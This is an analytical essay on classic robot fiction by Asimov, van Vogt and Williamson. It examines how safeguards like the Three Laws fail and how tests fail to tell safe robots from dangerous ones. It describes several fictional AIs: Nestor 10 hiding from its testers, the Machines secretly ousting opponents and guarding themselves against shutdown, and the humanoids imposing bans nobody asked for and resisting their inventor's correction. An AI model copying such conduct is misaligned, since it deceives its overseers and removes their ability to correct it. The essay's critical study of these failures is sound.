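| Nothing | The First Law doesn't force him to move | All 63 jump up, ten times each |
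| Electric cables that would destroy a robot | He will save himself while the others risk destruction | None of the 63 moves |
| Harmless infrared rays, which Calvin says are deadly gamma rays | He will know that the way is clear | One robot moves |

The first test produces 630 rescues and fails to identify Nestor 10, because it can only catch a robot that isn't trying to pass. With the clause removed, Nestor 10 no longer has to save people, but he still can, and his orders to hide give him good reason to copy the other robots.

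The second test fails because Calvin assumed that the 63 robots would act independently, but Nestor 10 had influenced the others. When she questions one of them, he explains that a robot who died on the cables could not save the man anyway, and would not be there to save anyone else later. One of the robots had suggested this to the rest, but he doesn't know which. The argument is sound, and 62 robots with an intact First Law accept it and stay seated while a weight falls towards a man.

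Calvin's third test uses Nestor 10's own argument to expose him. The ordinary robots have come straight from the factory and can't tell infrared from gamma rays, so they believe her warning and stay in their seats. Nestor 10 learned the difference while working at the station. He sees that the path is safe, assumes that the others see it too, and gets up to join the rescue he expects them to attempt.

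The robot then comes towards Calvin, muttering that nobody must find him, and lays a metal hand on her. The men outside flood the room with gamma rays, which destroy him without harming her. Calvin thinks he was trying to attack her and that what remained of the First Law was holding him back. So the law still had some force even in a robot she had considered dangerous enough to justify scrapping 62 others.

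### A robot or a very good man

In "Evidence" the Laws are intact, and the question is whether they apply to Stephen Byerley, a respected prosecutor who is running for mayor. Francis Quinn, a political boss who opposes him, claims that Byerley must be a robot because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep, and asks U.S. Robots to investigate. Calvin visits Byerley and offers him an apple, and he takes a bite. She admits that this proves nothing, since anyone who could build such a lifelike robot could give it a stomach.

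An X-ray would show whether Byerley is a robot, but he refuses one, citing his right to privacy. Only humans have that right, so Quinn could override it by proving that Byerley is a robot, but he needs the X-ray to prove that.

Calvin suggests watching how Byerley behaves. If he breaks one of the Laws, he is human, because a robot could not. If he obeys them, that proves little, since the Laws resemble the principles of most moral systems. A decent man also takes reasonable care of himself, respects proper authority, and protects others even at some risk to himself. Byerley has never asked for the death penalty, but a robot and a humane prosecutor would both behave that way.

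Byerley's good conduct is evidence that he is a robot, but it proves little. Suppose that one of 10,000 prosecutors is a robot, that the robot always keeps the Laws, and that one man in a hundred does too. About a hundred men and one robot would then be blameless, so learning that Byerley is blameless would raise the chance that he is the robot from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 101. Another hundred years of good conduct would not raise it further, because the hundred men would go on behaving well too.

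Everyone in the story believes that a single violation of the Laws would prove Byerley human. At a public speech, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him and says that a robot couldn't. Byerley knocks him down. Calvin declares that Byerley is human, and he wins the election. Later she tells Byerley privately that a robot could hit a man who was also a robot. The blow proves that Byerley is human only if the heckler was, and nobody X-rayed the heckler. Byerley doesn't confirm or deny her suggestion. Calvin tells her interviewer in *I, Robot* that she thinks he was a robot, but that he arranged for his body to be destroyed, so nobody will ever know.

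The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the definition of "human" among the quibbles that supply Asimov's plots. The definition matters in "Evidence" because the First Law protects only human beings, which leaves a robot free to hit anything it doesn't count as human. The people at the speech could not have told a human from a robot by looking. Googe (2017), a master's thesis on the robot stories, finds Asimov unclear about whether his robots are persons.

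Byerley's job also raises the problem of harm again, because a prosecutor sends people to prison, and most of them would call that harm. A robot could do this work only if it weighed the harm to the convict against the harm to his possible victims, and a mind that can do that for one criminal might do it for a whole population. Byerley returns in "The Evitable Conflict", where machines weigh harms in a way much like this.

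### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these stories come from undefined terms, modified rules, mistaken beliefs, and tests that a safe robot and a dangerous one would both pass. Most of the stories contain more than one of these causes.

| Story | Undefined term | Modified rule | Mistaken belief | Test that cannot discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Liar!" | Whether hurt feelings are an injury | None | None | None |
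| "Reason" | None | None | Earth does not exist | One well-handled storm |
| "Little Lost Robot" | Whether dropping a weight and not catching it is harm | Inaction clause removed | None that caused the danger | The first two tests |
| "Evidence" | Who counts as human | None | None | Good conduct, and then the punch |

Modified rules are the easiest of these problems to fix. U.S. Robots could have restored the missing clause and given Speedy an ordinary Third Law. No character tries to define harm. Bogert's "any kind" is the closest anyone comes, and following it destroys Herbie. The engineers can't correct Cutie's mistaken belief with more evidence, because he has an explanation for every piece they find. A test that gives the same result either way can be worse than no test, because people stop worrying when a robot passes it, as Powell does after the storm and the voters do after the punch.

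Asimov designed these stories as puzzles. "Reason" and "Liar!" each fill thirteen pages of the magazine, and in that space he had to create a danger and get rid of it. He could make the robots exactly as dangerous as the plot needed, which is a good reason not to treat the stories as evidence of how often safeguards fail.

The endings are less tidy than the objection suggests. Nobody corrects Cutie, and the people of Earth survive because his religion happens to require him to keep the dials level. "Evidence" ends without an answer. In "Liar!", Calvin understands Herbie only after he has humiliated her, and she then destroys his mind, the only one that knew how the company had come to make a telepathic robot. Lanning says she did it on purpose, and she doesn't deny it.

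"Little Lost Robot" comes closest to a proper solution, which depends on both Calvin's expertise and luck. Her first two tests fail. The third works because Nestor 10 happens to have been taught about radiation, unlike the other 62 robots, and momentarily forgets that they weren't. If he had remembered, he would have stayed seated with them, and the third test would have failed too.

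## Government by machine in "The Evitable Conflict" and The World of Null-A

Stephen Byerley, the prosecutor who may be a robot, has become World Co-ordinator by the time of "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world's economy, down to what every factory, farm and mine should produce. They are enormous positronic brains without personalities. People follow their advice because it is good. Famine, unemployment and war have ended. Nobody argues any more about who should own the factories, since any owner would run them as the Machines advise.

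Byerley sends for Susan Calvin, who is now nearly seventy, because small errors have appeared. World Steel has made twenty thousand long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing less than they should, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers. None of this is serious, and the world would use up the extra steel within days. But the Machines should not make any errors, and Byerley fears that if people lose faith in them, the wars will start again.

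In retelling the story, Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as "starting to glitch", which is also Byerley's first thought. He asks Vincent Silver, the director of research at U.S. Robots, to check them. Silver says that no human being could, because mathematicians spent years designing a brain to help them calculate, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued this way for ten steps. When Byerley then gives a Machine its own decision about steel and the actual outcome, and asks it to explain the difference, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

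Byerley visits the four regions, where the officials in charge tell him not to worry. But he notices that several of the people involved in the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and other powerful men who resent taking instructions from a Machine. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice. He plans to outlaw the Society and require anyone who wants an executive or technical post to swear that he is not a member. Calvin tells him that the plan won't work because he has the situation backwards.

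### Calvin's argument

Calvin thinks that the Machines are causing the errors deliberately, to move their opponents out of positions of influence. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Machines do not miscalculate.
2. Nobody can mislead them with false data.
3. Nobody can thwart them by disobeying, because they allow for disobedience in advance.
4. The Machines must therefore have intended the errors.
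5. They work for everyone, so the First Law forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm, where it used to protect each human being.
6. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else, so they have to protect themselves from people who want to get rid of them.

The errors have hurt such people. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, went out of business when a more efficient plant opened in the same city. The Machine had failed to warn him, and he now works for his competitor at lower pay. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, resigned after a cave-in, claiming that the Machine had changed its answer. The company that runs the Almaden mines is selling them, and Calvin expects the directors of World Steel to lose control of their industry. Vrasayana and Villafranca belonged to the Society, as did five of the steel directors and at least one man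 at the mining company.

The claim that the Machines do not miscalculate rests on Silver's word. He is sure they correct themselves, but his company built them and he admits he can't inspect them. Early in the conversation, Calvin offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that each Machine assumes the other three are right, so a fault in one would make all four give wrong answers. She never explains why she drops this idea.

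Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region and knows some robotics, vouches for the data. He says that a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit everything else it has learned. If someone told it that July temperatures in Iowa average 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to answer. Mackenzie thinks no human could invent false data that agreed with all the Machine's other data.

That is a fair defence against false data, but it does nothing about missing data, of which Asimov gives two examples. A site in Mexico once ran short of labour because there were too few women nearby, and nobody had thought to tell the Machine that this mattered. Mackenzie also describes buyers who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They can't explain how they do it, so nobody can give the Machine their knowledge. With gaps like these, an economy could easily produce too much steel by accident.

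Calvin also argues that the Machines can allow for disobedience. Suppose a Machine needs 99,000 tons of steel from a manager who always makes a tenth more than it recommends. It can recommend 90,000 tons and get the full amount, while the manager thinks he is defying it. This works only if the Machine can predict him. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to make a tenth more or a tenth less, no recommendation will reliably produce 99,000 tons. Calvin says the Machines know such tendencies exactly, but when Byerley objects, she concedes that she is guessing from a lifetime's experience with robots.

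The list of victims is weaker evidence than it looks. The Society recruits among people who run companies, so Byerley was likely to find members near any industrial mishap. Suppose one executive in ten belongs and each company has ten directors. About two companies in three would then have at least one member on the board, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Vrasayana and Villafranca are better evidence, because on the same assumptions two executives picked at random would both be members only one time in a hundred. But Byerley didn't pick them at random, and he never names a member connected with the lay-offs at Tientsin, one of the errors he started with.

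Calvin's widening of the First Law is the largest step, and it doesn't follow from anything before it. A Machine that served all of humanity could still have a law that protected each human being, just as a doctor who works for a whole town still has a duty to each patient. Once "humanity" replaces "a human being", the Machine may harm some people for the sake of the rest. Calvin says that it can't harm anyone "more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number, but the law as she restates it doesn't include this important limit.

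Self-preservation also has a higher priority for the Machines than for Speedy. His came last, under the Third Law, but the Machines have to preserve themselves under the First, because they can't look after humanity if someone abolishes them. Asimov gives them no fear of death or wish for power. They preserve themselves only because they couldn't carry out their task if they were switched off, and the same would be true of almost any task.

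Asimov probably meant readers to believe Calvin, since she is usually right about robots and nobody in the story refutes her. Her explanation fits the facts, but a fault in the planning system or a few gaps in its data would also explain them.

### Who decides what harms humanity

Calvin asks Byerley what harms humanity, then answers herself, "Economic dislocations most of all, from whatever cause." He agrees, and the rest of the argument depends on that answer. If they had decided that losing control of its own future harms humanity most, the same law would require the Machines to withdraw from government, or at least to say what they were doing. The widened law doesn't define harm, so whoever defines it decides what the Machines must do.

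Calvin then says that people don't know what is good for them in the long run, and that they might be happier in a farming society with less culture and fewer people, in complete anarchy, or under a rigid caste system. "Only the Machines know," she says, "and they are going there and taking us with them." She has no evidence that the Machines know this. They have planned the production of steel and yeast very well, which shows that they can meet a demand but not that they can tell whether people should want something else.

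Nor could anybody check. At the beginning of the story, waste in the Eastern Region's food industry has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent to something under a tenth, and Byerley reasonably takes this as a warning. After Calvin's explanation it no longer is one. If waste rises again, the Machines may be removing more opponents, and if it falls, they may have finished. Even a famine could be a step towards the smaller population that is secretly best for everyone. Calvin also treats the Machine's refusal to explain itself as support for her theory. It stays silent, she says, because the truth would hurt people's pride, and making them unhappy would be a harm. (She then tells the whole story to an interviewer, which the Machines ought to have prevented if she was right.)

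Powell used similar reasoning in the revised version of "Reason", where he took a robot's disobedience as a sign that it was protecting people. But that case involved one robot on one station, and people on Earth could still measure the beam. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines under suspicion supply the plans, predict the resistance and control the economy on which any opposition would depend.

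There is still a good case for the Machines. They have abolished hunger, and they deal with their enemies by giving them slightly worse jobs. Byerley, the elected politician, wants to ban a political group and impose an oath, which he admits would mean giving up some civil liberties. When he complains that mankind has lost its say in its future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces it didn't understand.

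Calvin's reply leaves out that the Machines act against their opponents, which droughts, floods and depressions don't do. People have slowly learned to cope with floods and depressions because neither adjusts to defeat their efforts. The Machines are identifying members of the Society and arranging for them to lose their jobs, and Calvin says they will deal in the same way with anyone who tries to stop them. A court could also strike down Byerley's oath, and voters could replace him.

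Calvin had approved of a similar arrangement in "Evidence", where she told Byerley that a robot would make the best possible civil executive because it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption. She added that the robot would step down after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. The Machines also keep their rule secret, but they never step down. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, and Asimov ends their conversation there.

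### The Zeroth Law

Asimov returned to the widened law thirty-five years later in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots, Daneel Olivaw and Giskard Reventlov, find that the Three Laws don't cover a threat to everyone on Earth. Daneel proposes a higher law, under which a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. He calls it the *Zeroth Law* because it comes before the First Law and overrides it when the two conflict.

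The wording is almost the same as Calvin's in 1950, but she inferred the rule from what the Machines appeared to be doing. Daneel and Giskard state the rule themselves, argue about it and have to act on it. Their enemies plan to make the Earth's crust slowly radioactive, which will eventually force its people to leave. Giskard can influence minds and could stop this, but he lets it happen because he believes humanity will be better off if it spreads through the galaxy. He can't be certain, and the strain of allowing so much harm based on a prediction destroys his brain.

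The Machines of 1950 show no such strain. They do far less harm than Giskard, but Calvin also assumes that they know what is good for humanity, an assumption Asimov drops in the later novel. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel, who has tried to follow the Zeroth Law for some twenty thousand years, admits that it never worked well in practice. He says that a robot can judge an injury to a person because a person is a concrete object, but humanity is an abstraction. Asimov had come to think that the hard part of the law was applying it, a difficulty Calvin had passed over in a few lines.

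### What the Games Machine does

*The World of Null-A* (van Vogt, 1948) describes a government that depends on a machine in quite a different way. *Astounding* serialised the novel in 1945, and van Vogt later revised it twice (Science Fiction Ruminations, 2011). The details below follow the second revision, from 1970, and may differ from the magazine version.

Summaries of *The World of Null-A* often contain small errors. The hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, lives in 2560, but FictionDB sets the novel in 2650. The Games Machine examines people and chooses who will rule Earth, but Science Fiction Ruminations describes the machine itself as the ruler.

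The examinations test *general semantics*, a programme for clearer thinking that Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer, set out in *Science and Sanity* (1933). Korzybski taught that people perceive only part of anything and then confuse their words with the thing itself. His best-known slogan is "the map is not the territory". "Null-A" is short for "non-Aristotelian", which Korzybski called his system because he blamed Aristotle's followers for the habit of sorting everything into two opposite classes. According to Icshi's *A. E. van Vogt and the Sanity of Anarchy*, he hoped to reduce conflict by getting people to perceive the same reality.

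Gosseyn's story shows the purpose of the training. He arrives in the city of the Machine grieving for his wife, Patricia, and learns that she is alive, is the president's daughter and has never married him. Someone has planted false memories in his mind. He reminds himself that believing in a marriage doesn't make it real, and his grief fades. In van Vogt's scheme, an untrained person would keep reacting to the word "wife".

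The games last thirty days. On the first day each candidate sits in a booth and has half an hour to define three terms, including null-A. A good answer shows that the candidate knows a word can have several meanings and that any definition leaves something out. More than 99 per cent pass. The later tests are much harder, and candidates who last until the seventh day qualify for jobs paying at least ten thousand dollars a year. Those who last longer become judges, governors or even president. The very best go to live on Venus, which is why Icshi's *Introduction to The World of Null-A* describes Earth's top administrators as the losers.

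Venus has about 240 million people and no president, council or police. Its citizens study what work needs doing before they choose a profession, and when a post opens, the applicants vote on which of them should have it. On Earth, the police and courts in the city of the Machine stop work for the month of the games, partly to find out how close the city's people are to living like Venusians. The Machine tells Gosseyn that the games are meant to teach everyone to use their nervous system well, not to make most people lose. It hopes that one day every candidate will last the full thirty days.

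The Games Machine is working towards a population that needs no rulers, and presumably no machine to select them. Calvin's Machines, by contrast, leave people unaware of who governs them and give them no practice in governing themselves. Van Vogt's scheme relies on an examination in clear thinking, which may not measure honesty or kindness. His characters mostly assume that sane people will also be good, and he offers the society on Venus as evidence.

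### How the conspirators beat it

In 2560 the Machine repairs itself, runs its own mine and laboratories, and can examine twenty-five thousand people at once. Frightened people called it a juggernaut when its designers were building it, but over three hundred years everyone has come to trust it as immune to bribery and corruption. Dr Lauren Kair, a psychiatrist, explains that its builders gave it three directives: it must run the games fairly, it must protect the development of null-A "in the broadest sense", and it may kill human beings only when they attack it directly.

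Unlike the Three Laws, these directives do not require the Machine to protect individual people. When gunmen chase Gosseyn to its base and he screams for help, it does nothing and they kill him, though he wakes up on Venus in another body. Later a robot plane acting for the Machine lands him near his enemies' base, tells him to let them capture him, and threatens to drive him out with gas if he refuses. It says the plan is designed to save his life, but admits that nobody has taken precautions to protect him.

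The president, Michael Hardie, gained his position by cheating. The Machine had refused to promote him further because it saw him as a potential dictator. He then joined a conspiracy backed by an interstellar empire that plans to invade Venus. "So you proceeded to prove that it was right?" Gosseyn asks him. Hardie says he would do the same again.

The conspirators can't bribe the Machine, so they interfere with it. The empire's agent, Jim Thorson, has brought a device called the Distorter, and they have hidden it in a wall of Patricia's apartment, close to the Machine. They use it to control the results of the games. By the middle of the novel they have murdered Hardie, and Thorson, who commands the planned invasion, is in first place to succeed him as president of Earth.

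The Machine knows that something is wrong but tells Gosseyn that it can only guess at the plot. It describes itself as an immobile brain, only dimly aware of what happens elsewhere. Gosseyn decides that it will never be trustworthy again, now that someone has found a way to interfere with it. The Machine doesn't survive the novel, but according to EBSCO's *The Null-A Trilogy by A. E. Van Vogt*, Dan Lyttle, a hotel night clerk from the earlier books, is rebuilding it in *Null-A Three* (1984).

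People were right that the Machine couldn't be bribed with money or office, but they took this as proof that its results were sound, even though an incorruptible machine can still be deceived. Hardie had supposedly won the presidency in an examination on null-A, yet he admits to his fellow conspirators that he never could understand what it teaches about the brain. An hour's questioning by any Venusian psychiatrist would probably have exposed him, but nobody thought to question him because the Machine had passed him.

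The authorities in van Vogt's novel could have guarded the Machine better, and independent examiners could have retested a few of the winners each year. Both are familiar remedies for this kind of failure, but neither would help Byerley. Retesting works in van Vogt's world because people know what a good candidate looks like, whereas Byerley has no independent measure of what is good for humanity. Guards would be protecting the Machines he has begun to fear.

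Asimov's Machines may also be vulnerable to the kind of tampering van Vogt describes. Byerley considers faulty circuits, false data and disobedience, but never asks whether someone has altered the Machines themselves. If a group had installed something like a Distorter, Silver could not have found it by examining the brains, because nobody understands them well enough. The group's rivals would have lost their jobs, and Calvin could have explained this as the Machines' concern for humanity.

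### Damon Knight's attack

The most famous criticism of the novel, which has little to do with machines, came from Damon Knight, a science fiction fan in his early twenties who later became a leading writer and critic. Soon after the serial ended in 1945, he attacked it at length in an amateur magazine. He argued that the plot was full of contradictions, false clues and irrelevant action, and that van Vogt named marvels without explaining them, so that readers didn't notice when the story stopped making sense. He also disliked the characters, the setting and the prose.

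Much of this is fair. The conspirators learn that Gosseyn has extra brain tissue that might make him dangerous. They lock him up, kill him when he escapes, and later offer him a leading post in the government of the solar system. Van Vogt gives reasons for some of these reversals, but they come so quickly that it is hard to judge whether they make sense. Troynovant's *The Null-A series* adds that the ominous month without police that opens the book never leads to much.

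Van Vogt replied to Knight in the same amateur magazine and predicted a brilliant career for him. In his introduction to the 1970 edition, quoting from memory, he wrote that Knight had called him "a pygmy writer working with a giant typewriter". He said he had decided to take the criticism seriously and had revised the book for this one critic, adding explanations he had long thought unnecessary. He was less patient with the historian Sam Moskowitz's claim that puzzled letters had poured in after the last instalment, and said he could count them on "one and a half hands".

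Knight also softened his criticism after van Vogt revealed that he used to wake himself every ninety minutes to take notes on his dreams. In a later comment quoted in the Wikipedia article on *The World of Null-A*, Knight's view was that if the stories had the consistency of dreams and affected readers powerfully, it was probably useless to attack them by ordinary standards. This is a generous way to judge a novel, but a book that needs to be judged this way is a poor source of careful reasoning about how a machine would behave.

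In his introduction to The World of Null-A, van Vogt explains general semantics and argues that the novel is about identity, with Gosseyn surviving death because his memories do. He never mentions the Games Machine there. In the first half of the book, the Machine talks with Gosseyn once, in the examination booth, and afterwards reaches him only through the robot plane. Most of the other chapters follow him through captures, escapes and attempts to find out who he is. Dr Kair eventually says that the Machine can think creatively but has no advantage over the human brain. He says it can examine twenty-five thousand people at once only because its builders connected twenty-five thousand electronic brains to do a routine job.

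## Protection without limit in Williamson's "With Folded Hands"

*Astounding Science Fiction* printed Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" in July 1947 under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" In the story, robots called humanoids take over a town without threatening anybody. They come to people's homes and offer to cook dinner, and the hero ends up unable to open his own bathroom door. Asimov's Machines and van Vogt's Games Machine, by contrast, stay in their own buildings and affect people through jobs and appointments.

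Members of the Science Fiction Writers of America voted "With Folded Hands" into the top ten of 76 of the longer stories published before 1966, as Bova explains in *Science Fiction Hall of Fame*.

### A free trial in Two Rivers

Underhill, the hero, sells androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are huge, clumsy household robots that can lay a table if he repeats the order slowly enough. He owes the bank money and can't pay for his next consignment. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new showroom on a vacant block, with a slim black robot in the window. The sign gives the company's name, the Humanoid Institute, and the single instruction that governs all its robots, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

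This instruction is the *Prime Directive*. According to Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), which relies on The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Williamson was the first to use the term in science fiction. (*Star Trek* later made it famous as the name of a rule against interfering with other civilisations, which is nearly the opposite.)

A humanoid greets Underhill by name and gives him a booklet of before-and-after pictures. In one pair, a woman toils at a typewriter, then lies on a beach while a humanoid types for her. The next morning another humanoid is waiting in his office with a contract that would assign all his property to the Institute in exchange for its service. When he refuses, the humanoid politely tells him that he has no choice, since the android business is always the first to collapse, and suggests that he consult his lawyer.

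One of Underhill's salesmen calls to resign because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. A customer returns the android she bought a week earlier. The bank, which has received a very large deposit from the humanoids, refuses Underhill another loan. He drives off in a rage and runs a stop light, and the policeman who pulls him over is a humanoid helping the force "temporarily". It explains, without fining him, that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that humanoids will soon drive every car.

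At home, Underhill's wife, Aurora, has accepted a free trial of a humanoid. It has cleaned the house, done her hair and given their daughter, Gay, a music lesson. Underhill orders it to leave, but it answers that it can go only if Aurora asks, and she starts to cry when he tries to persuade her. More humanoids arrive and rebuild the house around the family at no charge. The new doors have no knobs, so Underhill has to call a humanoid to open them.

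Underhill never signs the contract, but this makes little difference. He tries selling toys, and the humanoids give away better ones. They staff the bank that files for his bankruptcy and assist the judges and lawyers who handle the case. Within days they are knocking down his shop. Until then, he has lost his business much as any shopkeeper might lose one to a richer competitor with a better product. Customers, employees and the bank were entitled to make the choices they did. But once the humanoids run the shops, the police and the courts, people have nobody to appeal to when the humanoids start forbidding things.

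The full text of the novelette, which Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time* (1966), gives a reason for nearly every ban.

| What people may no longer do | Reason |
|---|---|
| Drive a car | It endangers human life |
| Cook | Stoves are hot and knives are sharp |
| Turn on a bath tap | Somebody might drown himself |
| Open a window | Somebody might fall or jump |
| Play with wooden blocks | Wood is hard and has splinters |
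| Eat sweets | Any excess weight shortens life |
| Read certain novels | They show unhappy people in dangerous situations |
| Do scientific research | Laboratories can produce dangerous things |

Aurora is delighted with the humanoids at first, but Underhill later finds her in tears, saying that she loathes every one of them. Their son, Frank, loses his football, skates and pocketknife and runs away, but a humanoid brings him back. Gay had hoped to be a great musician. Nobody forbids her to play, but she gives up the violin because she will never be as good as her new teachers.

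### The brain on Wing IV

Aurora likes to take in colourful tramps, and she has let the flat over the garage to an old man named Sledge. He tells Underhill that he built the first humanoids on a planet called Wing IV, 109 light-years away. As a young man he taught atomic theory at a small college and was keen on general semantics, the programme behind van Vogt's novel. He published a few pages of mathematics without realising that they described a weapon, whose beams could split the atoms of the silver coins in a man's pocket or the gold fillings in his teeth. Other physicists worked out the weapon too, and a war of less than a year wrecked the planet.

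An earlier war had killed the woman Sledge hoped to marry, and after this one he no longer trusted people at all. He set out to make robots that would clear the ruins and that no politician could use for war. Several politicians wanted robots without that restriction, so he fled with his best machines to an island with no survivors and finished the work there.

All the humanoids are the limbs and senses of one brain, the Central, which stands in a tower on Wing IV. It controls them and supplies their power through beams that cross space instantly. This is why a humanoid just out of its crate already knows Underhill's name. Sledge built a single brain because robots with separate brains were weak and stupid, and because people could tamper with them. He made the Prime Directive the basis of the Central's circuits and designed the Central to protect the directive from human interference.

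Sledge also exempted himself. The humanoids may not touch him, enter a place where he is, or interfere with his freedom unless he asks them to. He stayed at the Central for years, improving its power plants and planning how to introduce the service to new customers with as little opposition as possible. Underhill remarks that he has encountered these methods. Then a man crossed the mountains on foot to kill Sledge. The humanoids seized the man and operated on his brain. When Sledge next saw him, he was grinning foolishly and saying how much he liked the humanoids.

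The humanoids told Sledge that many other people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Directive. He toured the planet and found people living in luxury with nothing to do. When he went back to change the Directive, the humanoids ignored his exemption, dragged him away from the circuits and put him on a ship. He had wanted a machine that no ambitious general could reprogram, but it could not distinguish such a general from its regretful inventor, so it stopped him too.

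Sledge has since tried three times to attack Wing IV. He can't get near it, so he is building a device in the garage flat to ignite its seas from a distance by fusing the hydrogen in the water. The humanoids need power from the Central and should stop the instant it is gone. Underhill helps him finish the device. On the night they use it, Sledge asks him to watch the humanoids working on a roof across the alley and say when they stop, but they carry on building.

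A humanoid breaks the lock and comes in. It explains that the Central now has a shield, copied from equipment the would-be assassin carried. The humanoids have known about the project from the start. They let Sledge complete the device because they will need fusion power when they run out of heavy metals, and with it they can serve people "on every world of every star".

Sledge collapses. The humanoid does nothing, because his exemption forbids it to help or hinder him. Sledge gives up the exemption, and the humanoids carry him off. The next day he is pink and cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head. A humanoid tells Underhill that a brain tumour had made the old man imagine he was their inventor. Underhill quickly says he always knew Sledge was lying. When the humanoid notices that Underhill is trembling, he says he is perfectly happy and it won't need to operate on him. It drives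 him home, and he sits with his hands folded on his knees.

### From protection to control

Nobody in the novelette sets out the humanoids' reasoning in full, but their remarks to Underhill and Sledge supply the following argument:

1. Protecting people matters more than obeying them.
2. Almost everything people do carries some risk of harm.
3. The humanoids can prevent that harm, by doing the thing themselves or by forbidding it.
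4. Anyone who resists the humanoids threatens everybody's protection, so resistance is a danger too.
5. Therefore people may do almost nothing, and the humanoids must stop anyone who tries to change this.

The Prime Directive doesn't contain the first premise. It tells the humanoids to serve, obey and guard, without ranking them. Sledge needed protection to come first in some cases, since a robot that obeyed every order could be sent to bomb a city. But the humanoids also put protection first when Aurora asks for a sweet, which can harm only her. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do something. Sledge could have followed Mill and let the humanoids overrule an order only when it endangered somebody else.

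The second premise is true, but it leads to a ban only if no risk is small enough to accept. Suppose that cooking dinner gives Aurora 5 units of pleasure, that a bad burn would take away 100, and that she burns herself badly once in a thousand dinners. The expected loss per dinner is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1 units. If the humanoids weighed her pleasure against her safety, they would let her cook. If they ranked safety strictly above pleasure, they would compare only the chances of a burn, which are one in a thousand if she cooks and zero if a humanoid does. They would still ban her from cooking if her stove were a thousand times safer, because one in a million is more than zero.

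Strict ranking explains the sweets and the wooden blocks, though the humanoids do not follow it perfectly. They let Underhill and Frank go hiking in the new parks, where a boy could easily trip. It therefore goes a little too far to conclude that people may do almost nothing. They may still do nearly harmless things, such as playing cards, walking, or taking up a hobby with soft plastic, but they care about very few of them.

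The third premise justifies more control as the machines become more capable. Given the Prime Directive, one of Underhill's androids might only have followed Aurora around the kitchen and got in her way, but the Central can put a humanoid beside every person on a planet. Sledge would therefore have learned very little from a trial with a weak machine. His own trial was misleading for a different reason. The first humanoids worked on a ruined planet where most people were dead, and there was so much rubble to clear that he was delighted with them.

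The fourth premise follows from the others, though it sounds like an excuse. Sledge wanted to change the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose, and some would have died. To a machine that puts safety above everything else, he was therefore a real danger, much like the man who came with a gun. If any of the first three premises is wrong, the fourth prevents anyone from correcting it.

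The brain surgery requires a further premise, that unhappiness is itself a harm, because an unhappy man who sits quietly in a safe room is not at risk. The humanoids seem to accept this premise. They tell Underhill that they exist to increase people's happiness as well as their safety, although the Directive mentions only harm. Aurora might have been better off with robots that cared less about how she felt. They would still have taken her knives, but they would have had no reason to operate on her for being unhappy about it.

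### Three possible ways out

Sledge's exemption gives him the right to refuse the humanoids' care. They stay out of the garage flat, which keeps its cracked plaster and ordinary wooden door, and he can skip meals, handle sharp tools and work himself to exhaustion. After his last attack on Wing IV, the humanoids took his weapons and altered his companions' memories, but they let him go. The exemption fails only when he tries to change or destroy the Central, because the Directive outranks it.

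If everyone had the same right, most of the bans would disappear. Aurora could cook and Frank could have his skates. Driving would still need a rule, since a bad driver can kill other people. The right would do nothing for Gay, however. She is already free to play the violin, and she stops because the humanoids play better. Nor would it save Underhill's shop, because his customers left before anybody forbade them anything. (Kurt Vonnegut wrote a novel about that kind of loss five years later.)

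Williamson also shows the drawback of a right to refuse help. While Sledge lies gasping on the floor, a machine that could save him stands and watches. The exemption allows him to ask for help just this once, but he gives it up entirely because he thinks he has lost and no longer cares.

Aurora could have her sweets again if the duty to protect had a limit, such as acting only when a harm was serious and fairly likely. But Sledge would have had to specify whose risk the humanoids should measure. Suppose a game of football has a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given player. Someone who plays every week for ten years has about one chance in 2,000 of being killed, which many people would accept. But if a hundred million people play every week, about a hundred of them die every week. The Central looks after all of them at once, so it would judge those deaths both serious and practically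 certain. The limit works only if the humanoids apply it to each person's risk and ignore the total.

The remaining remedy is to define welfare more broadly. If harm included boredom, lost skills and having no say in one's own life, taking away a boy's football would injure him, and the humanoids would have to weigh that injury against the risk of a broken leg. This is the most appealing of the three remedies because it addresses what is wrong in Two Rivers. It might even help Gay, since a good guardian would notice that its own playing was harming her.

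But the humanoids already protect happiness as well as physical safety, and they use surgery to do it. They could treat boredom the same way, by removing a man's wish to do anything difficult. A wider definition would therefore have to cover what people do and decide for themselves, not only how they feel about it. Sledge would have found that hard to express in a circuit. He would probably have got some of it wrong, and the Central would have defended his mistakes as faithfully as it defends the Directive.

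Each remedy therefore needs some way for people to correct the machine later. Sledge did not provide one because anyone who could make the humanoids less protective could also make them into soldiers. He could have required many people to agree to any change, but this apparently never occurred to him, perhaps because he was alone on an island and had stopped believing in people.

### The clause about inaction

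If robots ranked Asimov's Laws strictly, the First Law's inaction clause ought to make them behave much like Williamson's humanoids. They would take Aurora's knives and ignore her order to return them.

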